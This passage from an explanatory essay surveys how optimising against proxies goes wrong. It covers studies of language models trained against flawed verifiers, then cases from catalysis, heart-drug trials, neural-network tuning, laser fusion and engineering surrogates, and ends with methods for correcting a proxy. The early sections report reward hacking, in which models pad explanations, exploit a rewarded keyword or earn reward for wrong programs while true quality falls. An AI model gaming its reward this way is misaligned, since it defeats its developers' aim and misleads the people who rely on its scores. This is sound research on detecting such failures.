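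Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the analysis before seeing the data. The plan set the number of steps and seeds, the division of the problems, the direction the results had to take and a margin of 1.5 points. Weak tests would count as no worse if the 95% upper bound on the loss stayed below that margin, and the bound was 0.75. Preregistration stops a researcher from choosing a convenient margin or stopping point afterwards.

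The plan required the labels to pass a check before training could start, and they failed it twice. In a blind review of 24 supposed false positives, eight verdicts depended on quirks of the test suites. In a second review, evidence overturned six of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong. Zhang published both failures and replaced sampling with a review of all 2,821 supposed false positives from the main experiment. Only 48% of them were truly wrong programs. The rest failed the extra tests because of problems such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits, so the weak tests had made fewer errors than first appeared.

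The margin was wide relative to the effect of training, which improved each arm by only about 2 points on the held-out problems. With an upper bound of 0.75, the weak tests could still have removed about a third of that gain. On the held-out problems where weak tests were most likely to accept wrong programs, the arm trained on weak tests did 1.6 points worse. Zhang labels that comparison exploratory, and the difference was in the opposite direction in a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B.

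The model did not learn to exploit the tests any further. False positives made up about 15% of rewarded programs in both the first and the last quarter of training, and untrained models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs. On the problem that produced wrong programs most persistently, all 55 were different, so the model had not settled on one trick. When right and wrong programs in the same group both passed, they earned the same reward, so nothing in the reward favoured the wrong ones. But in about 12% of groups with any passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so training reinforced only wrong programs.

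Zhang limits the claims to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 400 steps and short problems. A stronger model might find a general way to satisfy weak tests, and tests can miss more in longer tasks. Zhang cites work on coding agents in which the gap between passing checks and working correctly widened by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

### Seven faulty verifiers and an exact one

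*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of verifier error on one task. A set of rules uses ten facts, such as the user's role and login level, to decide whether to allow or block an AI agent's action. The model must explain each decision in two to four sentences. Since there are only 124,416 combinations of facts, a program can work out exactly which facts determined the decision.

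The exact reward rests on two quantities. Precision P is the share of the cited facts that matter, and recall R is the share of the necessary facts that the explanation cites. The reward is 2PR/(P + R), with small deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. The seven faulty verifiers each changed one part of this:

- The outcome-only verifier checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision.
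- The sufficiency verifier checked whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision.
- The recall-only verifier ignored precision.
- The noisy verifier randomly misread whether the explanation had cited each fact.
- The coarse verifier could not tell certain related facts apart.
- The outdated verifier lacked one of the rules.
- The last used a language model instead of a fixed program to identify the cited facts.

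Arunkumar and colleagues first audited each verifier. They wrote explanations of known quality for 60 cases, including some that cited every fact and some that cited only irrelevant ones. They then measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. They also measured each verifier's average error, and called a verifier optimistic if it overrated explanations on average and pessimistic if it underrated them. Then they trained Qwen3-4B against each verifier for 150 steps.

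In the table, quality is the exact reward on unseen rule sets, and the model started at 0.731. Paired figures come from two seeds. The last column is from a replication and shows how far each model fell short of one trained on the exact reward.

| Verifier | Selection error | Average error | Quality after training | Shortfall in replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | – |
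| Coarse | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0.844, 0.806 | 0.010, 0.019 |
| Outdated | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.875, 0.840 | −0.006, −0.013 |
| Language model | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.865 | not tested |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.821 | 0.024, 0.001 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.018, 0.012 |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.641 | 0.071, 0.068 |
| Recall-only | 0.19 | +0.05 | 0.692 | 0.122 |
| Sufficiency | 0.21 | +0.19 | 0.667, 0.639 | 0.083, 0.093 |
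| Outcome-only | 0.45 | +0.16 | 0.714 | 0.019, 0.094 |

Training with the sufficiency verifier lowered quality from 0.731 to 0.667, while the verifier's score reached 0.940. Citing more facts can never make an explanation less sufficient, so the model padded its explanations with unnecessary facts. One explanation from late in training cited eight facts when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, giving a true score of 0.55, but its sufficiency score was 1.

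The outcome-only verifier failed differently, by giving full marks to nearly every explanation. Nearly all of them stated the right decision, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

The outdated verifier did no measurable harm, although deleting a single rule could change up to 10% of all decisions. It scored explanations far too low but mostly ranked them correctly, and an error that preserves the ranking leaves the best option on top. Comparing explanations in groups probably also helped, because all eight in a group concern the same case. If the verifier has the wrong decision for that case, it penalises them all equally, and subtracting the group's average removes the penalty.

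Noise at 15% did more damage than the missing rule. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier finding that training tolerates 15% noise, because here 15% is the chance of misreading each of ten facts, so about 80% of explanations contained at least one misreading. The noise also had little chance to average out over only 1,200 marks (150 steps with eight explanations each). On average, the noisy verifier still favoured good explanations. If three facts matter, it sees about 2.6 relevant and 1.1 irrelevant facts in an explanation that cites exactly those three, compared with 2.6 relevant and 6 irrelevant in one that cites all ten.

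### Predicting the damage from an audit

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to their first set of runs:

shortfall ≈ β · s · u

Here, s is the selection error and u is the share of steps on which marks varied within the group. The slope β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, s is 0.209 and u is 0.547, so the formula predicts a shortfall of 0.207, close to the actual 0.204. For the outcome-only run, it predicts less than half of the actual shortfall.

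The sign of the average error probably matters as a clue, because a verifier that overrates explanations on average is more likely to overrate some kind that the model can learn to write, and overestimates are what mislead an optimiser. The sign has no effect by itself, since adding a constant to every mark leaves all advantages unchanged. The audit also depends on its examples. It exposed the sufficiency verifier because the test explanations included padded ones, and an auditor who hadn't thought of padding could have missed the problem.

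The damage recurred but was smaller when Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program in different software and varied the model, its initial training and the numerical precision. Sufficiency training left the model worse than exact training did in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The shortfall was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and the slopes fell to 0.57 and 0.18. Tests ruled out three technical explanations, but the cause remains unknown.

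The damage from 15% noise nearly vanished, with shortfalls of 0.018 and 0.012 and standard errors of roughly 0.03. The claim that moderate noise does more harm than a missing rule therefore depends on results from the first implementation. In an even earlier version of the training program, which didn't limit the size of each update, the same noise had reduced quality to 0.083. Damage from noise thus seems to depend heavily on the training method, but the padding recurred in every version.

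Arunkumar and colleagues also tried 14 real access policies, and the audit gave similar results. But the task was so easy that the model learned little even from the exact reward, and none of the differences in damage was statistically clear.

### Can the model reach the mistake, and does it compete with correct work?

The three studies' results are easier to reconcile if one considers what a model would have to do to earn the undeserved reward. Rewarding the word "python" was catastrophic for the two base models, but an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word and learned normally. When the verifier accepted "python" only half the time, the base models stopped exploiting it. Rewarding answers of a particular length mostly just delayed learning, because the models had difficulty producing answers of that length.

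Zhang's models could produce these mistakes, since they were already making them before training. But each wrong program earned a reward only on its own problem, so learning it did not help with the next one. A magic word or a padded explanation, by contrast, works on any problem. Gupta and Joshi class these weak tests among the errors that a model cannot exploit. More precisely, the models received undeserved rewards but did not learn to get more of them.

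Even if the model can exploit a verifier's mistake on every problem, the harm is limited when the rewarded behaviour is compatible with correct work. A model can write "Certainly" and then calculate correctly, so it stops improving but keeps what it has learned. The harm is greater when the verifier rewards inventing a program's output, which the model cannot do while also doing the arithmetic properly, or copying a wrong suggestion, which rules out giving the right answer. Padding falls in between, because a padded explanation still includes the important facts but buries them among others.

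A model's skill can also affect whether a mistake competes with correct work. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses, the base models learned from them at first and then levelled off. The instruction-trained Qwen model could already produce near misses, and its accuracy fell at every tolerance they tried except the tightest, 0.01%.

### Slow learning or a wrong endpoint?

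These runs were all too short for a flat curve alone to show that the model had finished learning. Egashira and colleagues describe random errors as delaying learning, yet OLMo finished 13.5 points behind when the verifier randomly rejected half of its right answers. Their training schedule shrinks the step size towards zero by step 500, so the curve would have flattened whether or not the model had more to learn.

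Whether the marks still vary is more informative. Under random errors they do, so the model can still learn from them. Under the 10% tolerance, almost every answer passed after step 50, so more of the same training could hardly have helped. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows the same contrast in only 80 steps on school maths problems. Training with a verifier that checked only the format of the answer produced 30% and 16% of the normal improvement in two runs, by which time 97% of answers had the right format. Random errors in 10% of the marks did not measurably reduce the improvement.

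Rising reward combined with falling true performance is clearer still, because slow learning cannot explain it. The "python" runs and the sufficiency runs both showed this pattern. The original runs with 15% noise are harder to interpret. Quality ended below its starting point, but the reward did not rise sharply, and the 1,200 noisy marks may have changed the model at random.

Short runs are much weaker evidence than long ones that a verifier is safe. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment with eight biases planted in language-model judges. Models began to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 steps and never exploited the other two. In other studies they cite, reward and true performance diverged at around steps 250 and 450. A 100-step experiment would have missed most of these effects. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues from runs of about that length that training is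 robust to erroneous rewards, but it includes no dedicated test for reward hacking. One of its small models also collapsed, with answers shrinking from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one by step 49.

Zhang tested the same concern by training two more models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, for 800 steps. The share of groups in which only false positives passed did not grow in either model. This is fairly strong evidence for DeepSeek, since the experiment could have detected a rise of about 3.5 percentage points over the run. The evidence for Llama is weaker, because the experiment would have missed a rise of about four points nearly two-thirds of the time. Both models were trained on the same 250 problems throughout.

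## Cases from physics, engineering and medicine

In the verifier experiments, researchers could compute the right answers, and they had often planted the errors themselves. In most other work, people find out that a proxy has moved the optimum only when they measure the quantity it stands for.

### Carbon monoxide on platinum

A carbon monoxide molecule on a flat platinum surface can sit directly above one platinum atom (the top site), between two (the bridge site) or in the hollow between three. At low temperature it should settle where it binds most strongly, so the true objective is the binding energy. Chemists usually calculate this energy with density functional theory, which derives a material's energy from the distribution of its electrons. The theory would be exact if anyone knew the formula for one part of the energy, called exchange-correlation, but nobody does, so chemists use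 approximate formulas called functionals.

Feibelman, Hammer and colleagues (2001), in *The CO/Pt(111) Puzzle*, compared the common functionals using independently written programs at several laboratories. At low coverage, every calculation made the hollow site more stable than the top site, by 0.10 to 0.45 electronvolts (eV). But an earlier experiment had found about 88% of the molecules at top sites and the rest at bridge sites. Microscope images taken at 4 degrees above absolute zero also appeared to show none in hollows.

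More detailed calculations still gave the wrong site, the hollow. When Feibelman and colleagues described the electrons in much more detail, the hollow's lead fell only from 0.15 to 0.13 eV. Several earlier calculations had found the right site, but probably only because they were too coarse. Grinberg, Yourdshahyan and Rappe, in *CO on Pt(111) puzzle; A possible solution*, found that the error grew as their calculation became more precise. Their program replaces the true forces around each carbon and oxygen nucleus with simpler ones. As they gradually shrank the region where it does this, the hollow's lead grew from 0.007 to 0.082 eV, approaching the 0.10 eV that Feibelman and colleagues had found without this simplification.

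Grinberg and colleagues also estimated the error at each site. Nobody has measured binding in the hollow, but it must be weaker than at the bridge site, which gives an upper limit.

| Site | Calculated binding (eV) | Real binding (eV) | Overestimate (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.73 | 1.68 | 0.05 |
| Hollow | 1.81 | at most 1.63 | at least 0.18 |

The measured value is uncertain by 0.12 eV, but this shifts both rows together. The calculation overrates the hollow by at least 0.13 eV relative to the top site, which is more than enough to reverse their order if the hollow's true shortfall is 0.05 eV.

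Feibelman and colleagues looked for other explanations, including hydrogen contamination, surface defects, magnetism and the molecule's vibrations, but none resolved the conflict. They left open the possibility that an unknown barrier keeps molecules out of the hollows. Later work points to the functionals instead. Patra, Peng and colleagues (2018), in *Re-thinking CO adsorption on transition-metal surfaces*, attribute the conflict to self-interaction error, in which an electron partly interacts with itself. The error puts an empty orbital of the carbon monoxide molecule too low in energy, so too much charge flows into it from the metal. This exaggerates the binding, especially in the hollow.

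To test the explanation, Patra and colleagues corrected only the electron distribution. They calculated it with an extra term that counteracts the error, and then applied the ordinary functional to the result. The correction weakened the binding by 0.25 eV at the top site and by 0.48 eV in the hollow, so that binding was 0.08 eV stronger at the top site. It changed the energy of a free molecule by less than 0.015 eV and did not change that of bare platinum. Tests on the molecule and the metal separately would therefore have missed the fault, which appears only when the two can exchange charge.

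The same tendency can be harmless on other metals. Functionals that favour hollows give the right answer for palladium and nickel, where carbon monoxide sits in hollows. A chemist who had checked the method only on those metals would have had good reason to trust it.

One of several remedies now available is the random phase approximation, which takes more computation. Shi and Berkelbach (2026), in *Practical and accurate density functionals for transition-metal heterogeneous catalysis*, report that it predicts stronger binding at the top site on platinum, rhodium and copper, by 0.16 to 0.50 eV. *Quantum Many-Body Simulations of Catalytic Metal Surfaces* (2025) reports that it underestimates how strongly carbon monoxide binds to copper, but it still ranks the sites correctly.

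Shi and Berkelbach propose a less computationally demanding functional that still takes about 20 times as much computation as a standard calculation. It puts the top site on platinum ahead by only 0.006 eV, although its average error on 39 measured binding energies is 0.18 eV. Errors at two sites on the same metal probably largely cancel, but such a narrow lead is weak evidence by itself. The lead grows steadily as they include more exact exchange, which reduces self-interaction error, and this trend is more persuasive.

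In *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a functional partly on results from the random phase approximation. It avoids the extra computation that exact exchange requires and predicts the top site. It still predicted the top site when trained without any data on solid platinum or its surfaces, so it had not simply memorised the answer.

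Many chemists now use machine-learned models that imitate density functional calculations with much less computation, but these models can also reproduce the original error. *Assessing the Transferability of General-Purpose Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Heterogeneous Catalysis* (2026) counts such a model as accurate on this problem if it reproduces the site order of a standard functional, while noting that this order differs from experiment. This tests imitation fairly, but a model that passes will put carbon monoxide in the wrong place, and more training data from the same functional would only make it do so more reliably.

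### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

In the 1980s cardiologists knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping to prevent those deaths. Suppression was a proxy for the true objective, survival.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this reasoning. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and only patients whose extra beats were successfully suppressed went on to the main comparison. The trial then assigned them at random to the drug or a placebo. These are the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

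| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate. In a later stage of the trial, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest during their first two weeks on a third drug, moricizine, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

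The drugs also slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract, an effect the proxy did not measure. In damaged muscle, a slower signal can circle back and set off a fatal rhythm, even in a patient who otherwise has few extra beats.

More precise heart recordings would not have revealed this, since every patient in the main comparison had already shown good suppression. Doctors lacked a count of deaths with and without the drugs. That count also has random error, so a trial with a tenth as many patients could easily have missed the difference.

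Statisticians call this kind of result the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves a surrogate (a stand-in for the outcome that matters), and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen in three ways.

- The treatment also affects the outcome by another route. The drugs caused 4.8 extra deaths per 100 patients overall. If suppressing the extra beats prevented one death per 100, the drugs' other effects must have caused 5.8.
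- Something else causes both the surrogate and the outcome. Extra beats may largely be a sign of a badly damaged heart, in which case suppressing them leaves the damage as it was. Even a small harmful side effect then makes the treatment harmful overall.
- The treatment improves the surrogate in the wrong people. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure in 90 patients whose pressure poses no danger to them, and raises it in 10 for whom it does. Average pressure falls, but more patients die.

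The trial measured only the total effect of each drug, so it cannot show how much good suppression did, if any. Its results fit the first explanation, perhaps combined with the second. The third explanation shows that a surrogate can fail even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate and there is no confounding. A treatment can be an unsafe choice even if it improves the surrogate on average and the surrogate predicts the outcome on average.

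### Small neural networks as proxies for large ones

Training a large language model is too expensive to repeat many times, so developers often choose settings such as the learning rate, or step size, by experimenting on a smaller model. The true objective is the large model's performance as a function of the learning rate, and the small model's performance is the proxy.

Under the usual parametrisation (the rules that set a network's initial weights and step sizes), the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider. Adam, the usual training algorithm, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the network's width. Each unit adds up signals from n units in the previous layer, so if the n weight changes mostly push its output in the same direction, the output changes about n times as much as it would from one weight change. A learning rate that suits a width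 of 256 then causes changes 32 times as large at a width of 8,192, which can make training unstable.

Testing more learning rates on the small network, or averaging over more random seeds, would locate its best learning rate more precisely but would not show how much the best learning rate changes with network width.

Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues addressed this with maximal-update parametrisation, or μP. With Adam, it divides the hidden layers' learning rate by their width and adjusts the initial weights and the output layer. Each step then changes the network's internal signals by about the same amount at any width, and the best base learning rate hardly changes. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning took only 7% as much compute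 as the training run. The small model performed far worse than the large one, but this difference did no harm to the tuning because both models ranked the learning rates almost identically.

The theory behind μP covers changes in width. Yang and colleagues relied on experiments for changes in depth, batch size and training length, and they warned that settings meant to prevent overfitting may not transfer. In 2025 Nolan Dey and colleagues found that the best learning rate can still shift when a network gets deeper. They proposed further scaling rules, called CompleteP, which reduced computation by 12% to 34% compared with the best earlier method.

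In another 2025 study, Atli Kosson and colleagues questioned the theory's explanation of why μP works. They found that its assumption about how signals and weight changes line up held only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, updates stayed consistent across widths mainly because of weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. They could largely replace μP's scaling with a different schedule for raising the learning rate early in training. Developers can still use μP where they have seen it work, but its success at one combination of settings is weaker evidence about other combinations than the theory suggests.

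### Laser fusion

In one kind of laser fusion, beams compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until the nuclei fuse. Fast simulations treat the capsule as a perfect sphere throughout its collapse, so they leave out uneven laser light, flaws in the capsule and the growth of small ripples. They tend to favour designs that squeeze the fuel very hard, the same designs that ripples damage most. A finer grid would not correct this bias, because the simulation would still treat the capsule as a perfect sphere.

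In 2019 Varchas Gopalaswamy and colleagues reported a way to use these simulations without adding the missing physics. They used earlier shots on the OMEGA laser at the University of Rochester to fit a statistical formula that predicted the measured results from the simulated ones. They then searched for designs that scored well under the corrected prediction, tested them on the laser and added the new results to the data. This process tripled OMEGA's fusion yield.

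The mapping had to be fitted to real shots, and it could correct for the neglected effects only if they were repeatable. If similar designs lost similar amounts of energy to ripples each time, researchers could estimate the loss from past shots. Random losses would have added scatter that the mapping could not correct. The new designs also had to stay fairly close to the old ones, because the mapping, like calibration with a discrepancy term, is less reliable far from the data. The mapping led to better designs, but nobody knows how close they came to the best possible one.

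### A surrogate that misled the search for a radio filter

Engineers also train neural networks, called surrogates, to imitate slow simulations. A surrogate can be wrong even if the simulation includes all the relevant physics. Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, studied surfaces that let some radio frequencies through and block others. Each surface repeats a tile of 18 × 18 squares, each either metal or empty. Even if the tile has to be symmetrical, there are about 35 trillion possible designs.

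Xue and colleagues spent about two months simulating 10,000 random tiles and trained a surrogate on 8,000 of them. Its average error on unseen tiles was only 0.02 to 0.03. They then used particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate designs move through the space of designs, each drawn towards the best design it has found so far and towards the best that any of them has found. One target was a band-stop filter, which blocks a range of frequencies, and the other a band-pass filter, which lets a range through. A run counted as a success if a full electromagnetic solver put the design's error against the target below 0.1. They ran each method 100 times:

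| What guided the search | Band-stop successes | Band-pass successes |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, with a shared best design | 10% | 0% |
| Surrogate, without a shared best | 28% | 99% |
| Full solver, without a shared best | 79% | 100% |
| Surrogate plus one solver check per round | 45% to 52% | 100% |

With a shared best design, the surrogate usually predicted an error below 0.05, but the solver showed that the designs were much worse. Band-pass behaviour was more common in the training data, and Xue and colleagues suggest that the surrogate had learned to predict it even for unfamiliar tiles.

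The search method caused part of the problem. If the surrogate badly overrated one design, that design remained the shared best and kept attracting all the others. Without the shared best, the same surrogate was nearly as good as the solver for band-pass filters. Part of this improvement may come from the final check, in which Xue and colleagues ran the solver on the top-ranked design from each round. A search without a shared best probably gave this check a wider variety of designs to choose from.

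Querying the surrogate again about the same tile would have returned the same answer. More training data would have helped, because the surrogate's accuracy was still improving at 8,000 tiles, but no feasible dataset could cover 35 trillion. The solver checks in the last row were a better use of computing. The faster of the two versions took 158 seconds per run, compared with 1,419 when the solver evaluated every design.

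That version used a law of physics to estimate where the surrogate was unreliable. The electric field must be continuous across the surface, which fixes a relation between the transmitted and reflected waves. The more a prediction broke this relation, the larger its error tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. But without solver checks during the search, steering towards uncertain designs gave a band-stop success rate of only 23% to 24%, no better than the plain surrogate. Combining the uncertainty estimates with solver checks raised the rate to about 50%.

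Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, describe the same problem in the design of inductors for radio chips and call it the "optimization illusion". Engineers usually pick training designs at random from the range of possible shapes. Most of these shapes have ordinary performance, so the surrogate has few training examples near the limits of performance, where an optimiser's search leads. Song and colleagues therefore choose extra training designs whose predicted performance is far from that of any design already in the dataset.

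### A surrogate that mostly worked

*Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (Valiyev, Cornelio and Jafarpour, 2026) reports much better results with an oil well. The operator chooses the pressure at the bottom of the well at about 20 points in time. Lower pressure draws oil out faster but also lets the surrounding rock squeeze the cracks the oil flows through. The best plan balances early production against this damage.

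In one study, researchers trained a small neural network on a simulator that models oil flow and rock stress. The network's error was below 2% for the pressure plans at the start of the search and below 5% for the optimised plans. Production under the optimised plans came within a few percent of that achieved when the full simulator guided the search.

Valiyev and colleagues attribute this mainly to their choice of training examples. In their early attempts, the example plans were too irregular or too similar, and the error at the optimum exceeded 5%. They then trained on smooth, realistic plans like those the optimiser was likely to visit. Limits on how quickly the pressure could change also kept the search among plausible plans. Three starting points still gave larger discrepancies, mostly because the search had moved near or beyond the edge of the training data. In one of these, the search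 also settled on a different local optimum. Even then, the plans were still close enough to the best region to be good starting points for the full simulator.

Running simulations to train the network reduces the time it saves. A search took one or two minutes with the network and one or two days with the simulator, but the training sets typically contained 50 to 150 simulations of 5 to 18 minutes each, or between 4 and 45 hours in total. The method saves the most time when engineers use the same network for many searches.

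The network could learn about the damage to the rock only because the simulator included it. Some earlier models of such wells covered only the flow of oil, so in them the cracks stayed open however low the pressure fell. In the comparison by Valiyev and colleagues, the flow-only model predicted the highest production, and they warn that such models can make aggressive pumping look better than it is. A network trained on a flow-only model could match it almost perfectly and still produce plans that pump too hard. The simulator with rock stress is itself a proxy, and Valiyev and colleagues did not test the optimised plans on a real well.

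## Telling the errors apart and correcting the proxy

No one can tell from a proxy's scores alone what kind of error they contain. Finding out requires taking another reading, retraining the proxy on new data, building a second proxy on a different mechanism, or measuring the true objective. Each test tends to take more resources than the one before, and the later ones detect errors that the earlier ones miss.

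### Four tests and what they miss

Scoring the same option several times reveals fresh noise, and the spread of the scores shows how many readings the owner needs. Repeats don't reveal an error that stays the same. Proxy B gives 50 at speed 10 every time, but this consistency is not evidence of accuracy. Repeats can also understate the noise if their errors share a cause. Ten gauge readings taken on one cold morning all include any error the cold caused, so it is better to spread them over several days.

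If the owner fitted the proxy to data, they can collect a second dataset, fit the proxy again, and use the new copy to score the option that won under the first. The luck that helped that option win is absent from the new data, so a large drop in its score suggests fixed random error.

A structural error usually survives this test. An owner who fitted the half-wear formula to new readings at speeds 0 to 4 would get much the same wrong peak. Readings from other speeds would move the peak, so the new data should cover different options from the old data. For a reward model, the new data should also include new labels, preferably from different people.

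Comparing a proxy with one that rests on different assumptions may reveal errors that remain after retraining. Suppose an engineer writes proxy C, 8x − x², which includes all the wear but underestimates the price of the goods. It peaks at speed 4, while proxy B peaks at speed 10. The owner then knows that at least one of them is badly wrong, though not which. The owner would learn less if the two agreed, because both could omit the same mechanism. For example, independently written programs at several laboratories all predicted the wrong position for carbon monoxide on platinum because they used similar approximations for the electrons.

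The most direct test is to measure the true objective at the option that the proxy ranks first. Proxy B predicts 50 at speed 10, but a single gauge reading there would be near 0, ten standard deviations lower. The owner should also compare the result with the best option already known, because the true value of the option that wins a noisy search is usually below the proxy's prediction, even when that option is the right choice.

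This test can miss a better option that the proxy underrates. If the measured value matches the prediction, the proxy has not overrated the chosen option, but it may have underrated others. The test does give a guarantee if the proxy underrates nothing. In that case f(x*) ≤ g(x*) ≤ g(x̂), and therefore

regret ≤ g(x̂) − f(x̂)

If a proxy never underrates an option, the regret is at most the gap between the chosen option's predicted value and its measured value. Proxy B never underrates a speed, and it predicts a value of 50 at speed 10, where the measured value is 0. The regret is therefore at most 50, and the actual regret is 25. A gap of zero would prove that the optimiser had found the true optimum.

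Measuring the true objective can be slow, expensive and, as in the heart-drug trial, dangerous.

### Why accuracy on past data is weak evidence

Testing a proxy on options whose true values are already known would take much less work, but a sample of ordinary options may contain none of the errors that produce the extreme scores an optimiser looks for. Suppose a reward model scores 9,999 out of every 10,000 answers perfectly and wildly overrates the other one. A test on 500 random answers has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. A search through 10,000 random answers has a 63% chance of including at least one overrated answer, and will choose one if it does.

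*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on how well a reward model's test accuracy predicts the outcome of optimisation. In one study it cites, researchers trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised a language model against each, using the other reward models as stand-ins for the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set, and the outcome was 0.75 for best-of-K selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy therefore helps predict the outcome, but reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different regret. In another study, the most accurate of four reward models produced the worst language model. That result could easily be due to chance, since the four averages differed by only 1.2 points and each came from a single run.

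A poor overall record can also be misleading. Andrés-Thió, Muñoz and Smith-Miles (2024), in *Characterising Harmful Data Sources When Constructing Multi-Fidelity Surrogate Models*, describe earlier advice that engineers should ignore a fast, approximate simulation unless it correlates strongly with the accurate one. They had previously found that an approximate simulation with a low overall correlation can still improve a surrogate if it is often accurate locally. Proxy B fits this description. Its correlation with the true value is only 0.27 over all eleven whole-numbered speeds, yet it ranks every speed up to 5 correctly. The owner can use such a proxy if they correct it as they go and limit how far they trust it.

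### Correction inside a trust region

A trust region is a limit on how far one step of a search may go. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* (1998), use one to combine a cheap model with a few accurate measurements. With the signs reversed, because they minimise, their method repeats four steps:

1. Measure the true value and slope at the current point xₖ, and correct the proxy so that it matches both.
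2. Find the option that maximises the corrected proxy within a distance Δ of xₖ.
3. Measure the true value of that option, and divide the actual gain by the predicted gain.
4. Move there if the true value has improved, and otherwise stay. Then resize Δ. If the ratio is below about 0.1, cut Δ to a fraction of the step just tried. If it is above about 0.75, enlarge Δ. In between, set Δ to the length of the step.

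The simplest correction adds a constant and a slope to the proxy:

a(x) = g(x) + [f(xₖ) − g(xₖ)] + [f′(xₖ) − g′(xₖ)] · (x − xₖ)

For proxy B, the corrected slope at speed x is 10 − x − xₖ, so the corrected proxy peaks at 10 − xₖ. Without a limit, an owner who starts at speed 2 moves to 8, corrects the proxy there, moves back to 2, and keeps alternating. Both speeds are worth 16, so the owner gains nothing. Matching the value and slope is not enough, because the corrected proxy still has only half the true curvature.

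With an initial limit of 2, and a rule that doubles or halves, the search goes as follows:

| Current speed | Limit | Proposed speed | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | Move to 4, double the limit to 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Stay at 4, cut the limit to 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 | Move to 5 |

At speed 5 the true slope is zero and the corrected proxy peaks at the current point, so the search stops. It has used true values at four speeds and true slopes at three. It lands exactly on 5 because the proxy has half the true curvature, which makes each unrestricted step twice as long as it should be, and halving the step corrects this. With a different fault in the proxy, the search would approach the peak more gradually.

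The limit works because the correction removes the constant and the slope of the proxy's error, leaving only its curvature. For proxy B, the remaining error at a distance s from the current point is s²/2, while the predicted gain is roughly the true slope times s. As s shrinks, the error becomes negligible compared with the gain, so a short enough step in the proposed direction must improve the true value unless the true slope is zero.

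Alexandrov and colleagues use this to outline a convergence proof. They assume that the true objective is bounded above (below when minimising), that its slope is uniformly continuous, and that the curvature of the corrected proxies stays within some bound. They also assume that each step's predicted gain is at least a fixed fraction of the gain that a straight line with the true slope would predict within the step-size limit. Under these assumptions, the true slope comes arbitrarily close to zero during the search. With a stricter rule, which accepts a step only if the actual gain exceeds a fixed fraction of the predicted gain, the slope converges to zero.

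The proof holds even if the proxy's peak is far from the true one. But a slope of zero only guarantees a stationary point, which may be a minor local peak. If the machine had a second, higher peak beyond speed 10, this search would still stop at 5.

Alexandrov and colleagues also describe a better correction that makes the limit less important. It multiplies the proxy by an estimate of the ratio f/g, fitted to the ratio's value and slope at the current point. Correcting proxy B at speed 2 puts its peak at 5.98, and correcting it again at 5.98 puts the peak at 4.74, so the owner gets close to the optimum in two steps without any limit.

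### Proxies with the wrong peak but similar curvature

Instead of a hard limit, the owner can subtract a penalty that grows with the length of the step. Woodworth, Mishchenko and Bach (2023), in *Two Losses Are Better Than One*, analyse this approach for cases where the true slope is expensive to measure and may be noisy. In the notation used here, the next point maximises

a(x) − (x − xₖ)²/(2η)

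where a is the corrected proxy and a smaller η means a shorter step. The method works if the proxy's error is δ-smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most δ for each unit of distance, and if η is at most 1/(4δ).

The slope of proxy B's error at speed x is x, so δ is 1 and η can be ¼. Setting the slope of the expression to zero gives

xₖ₊₁ = 2 + 0.6xₖ

From speed 2 the search goes to 3.2, 3.92 and 4.35, and each step reduces the distance to speed 5 by 40%.

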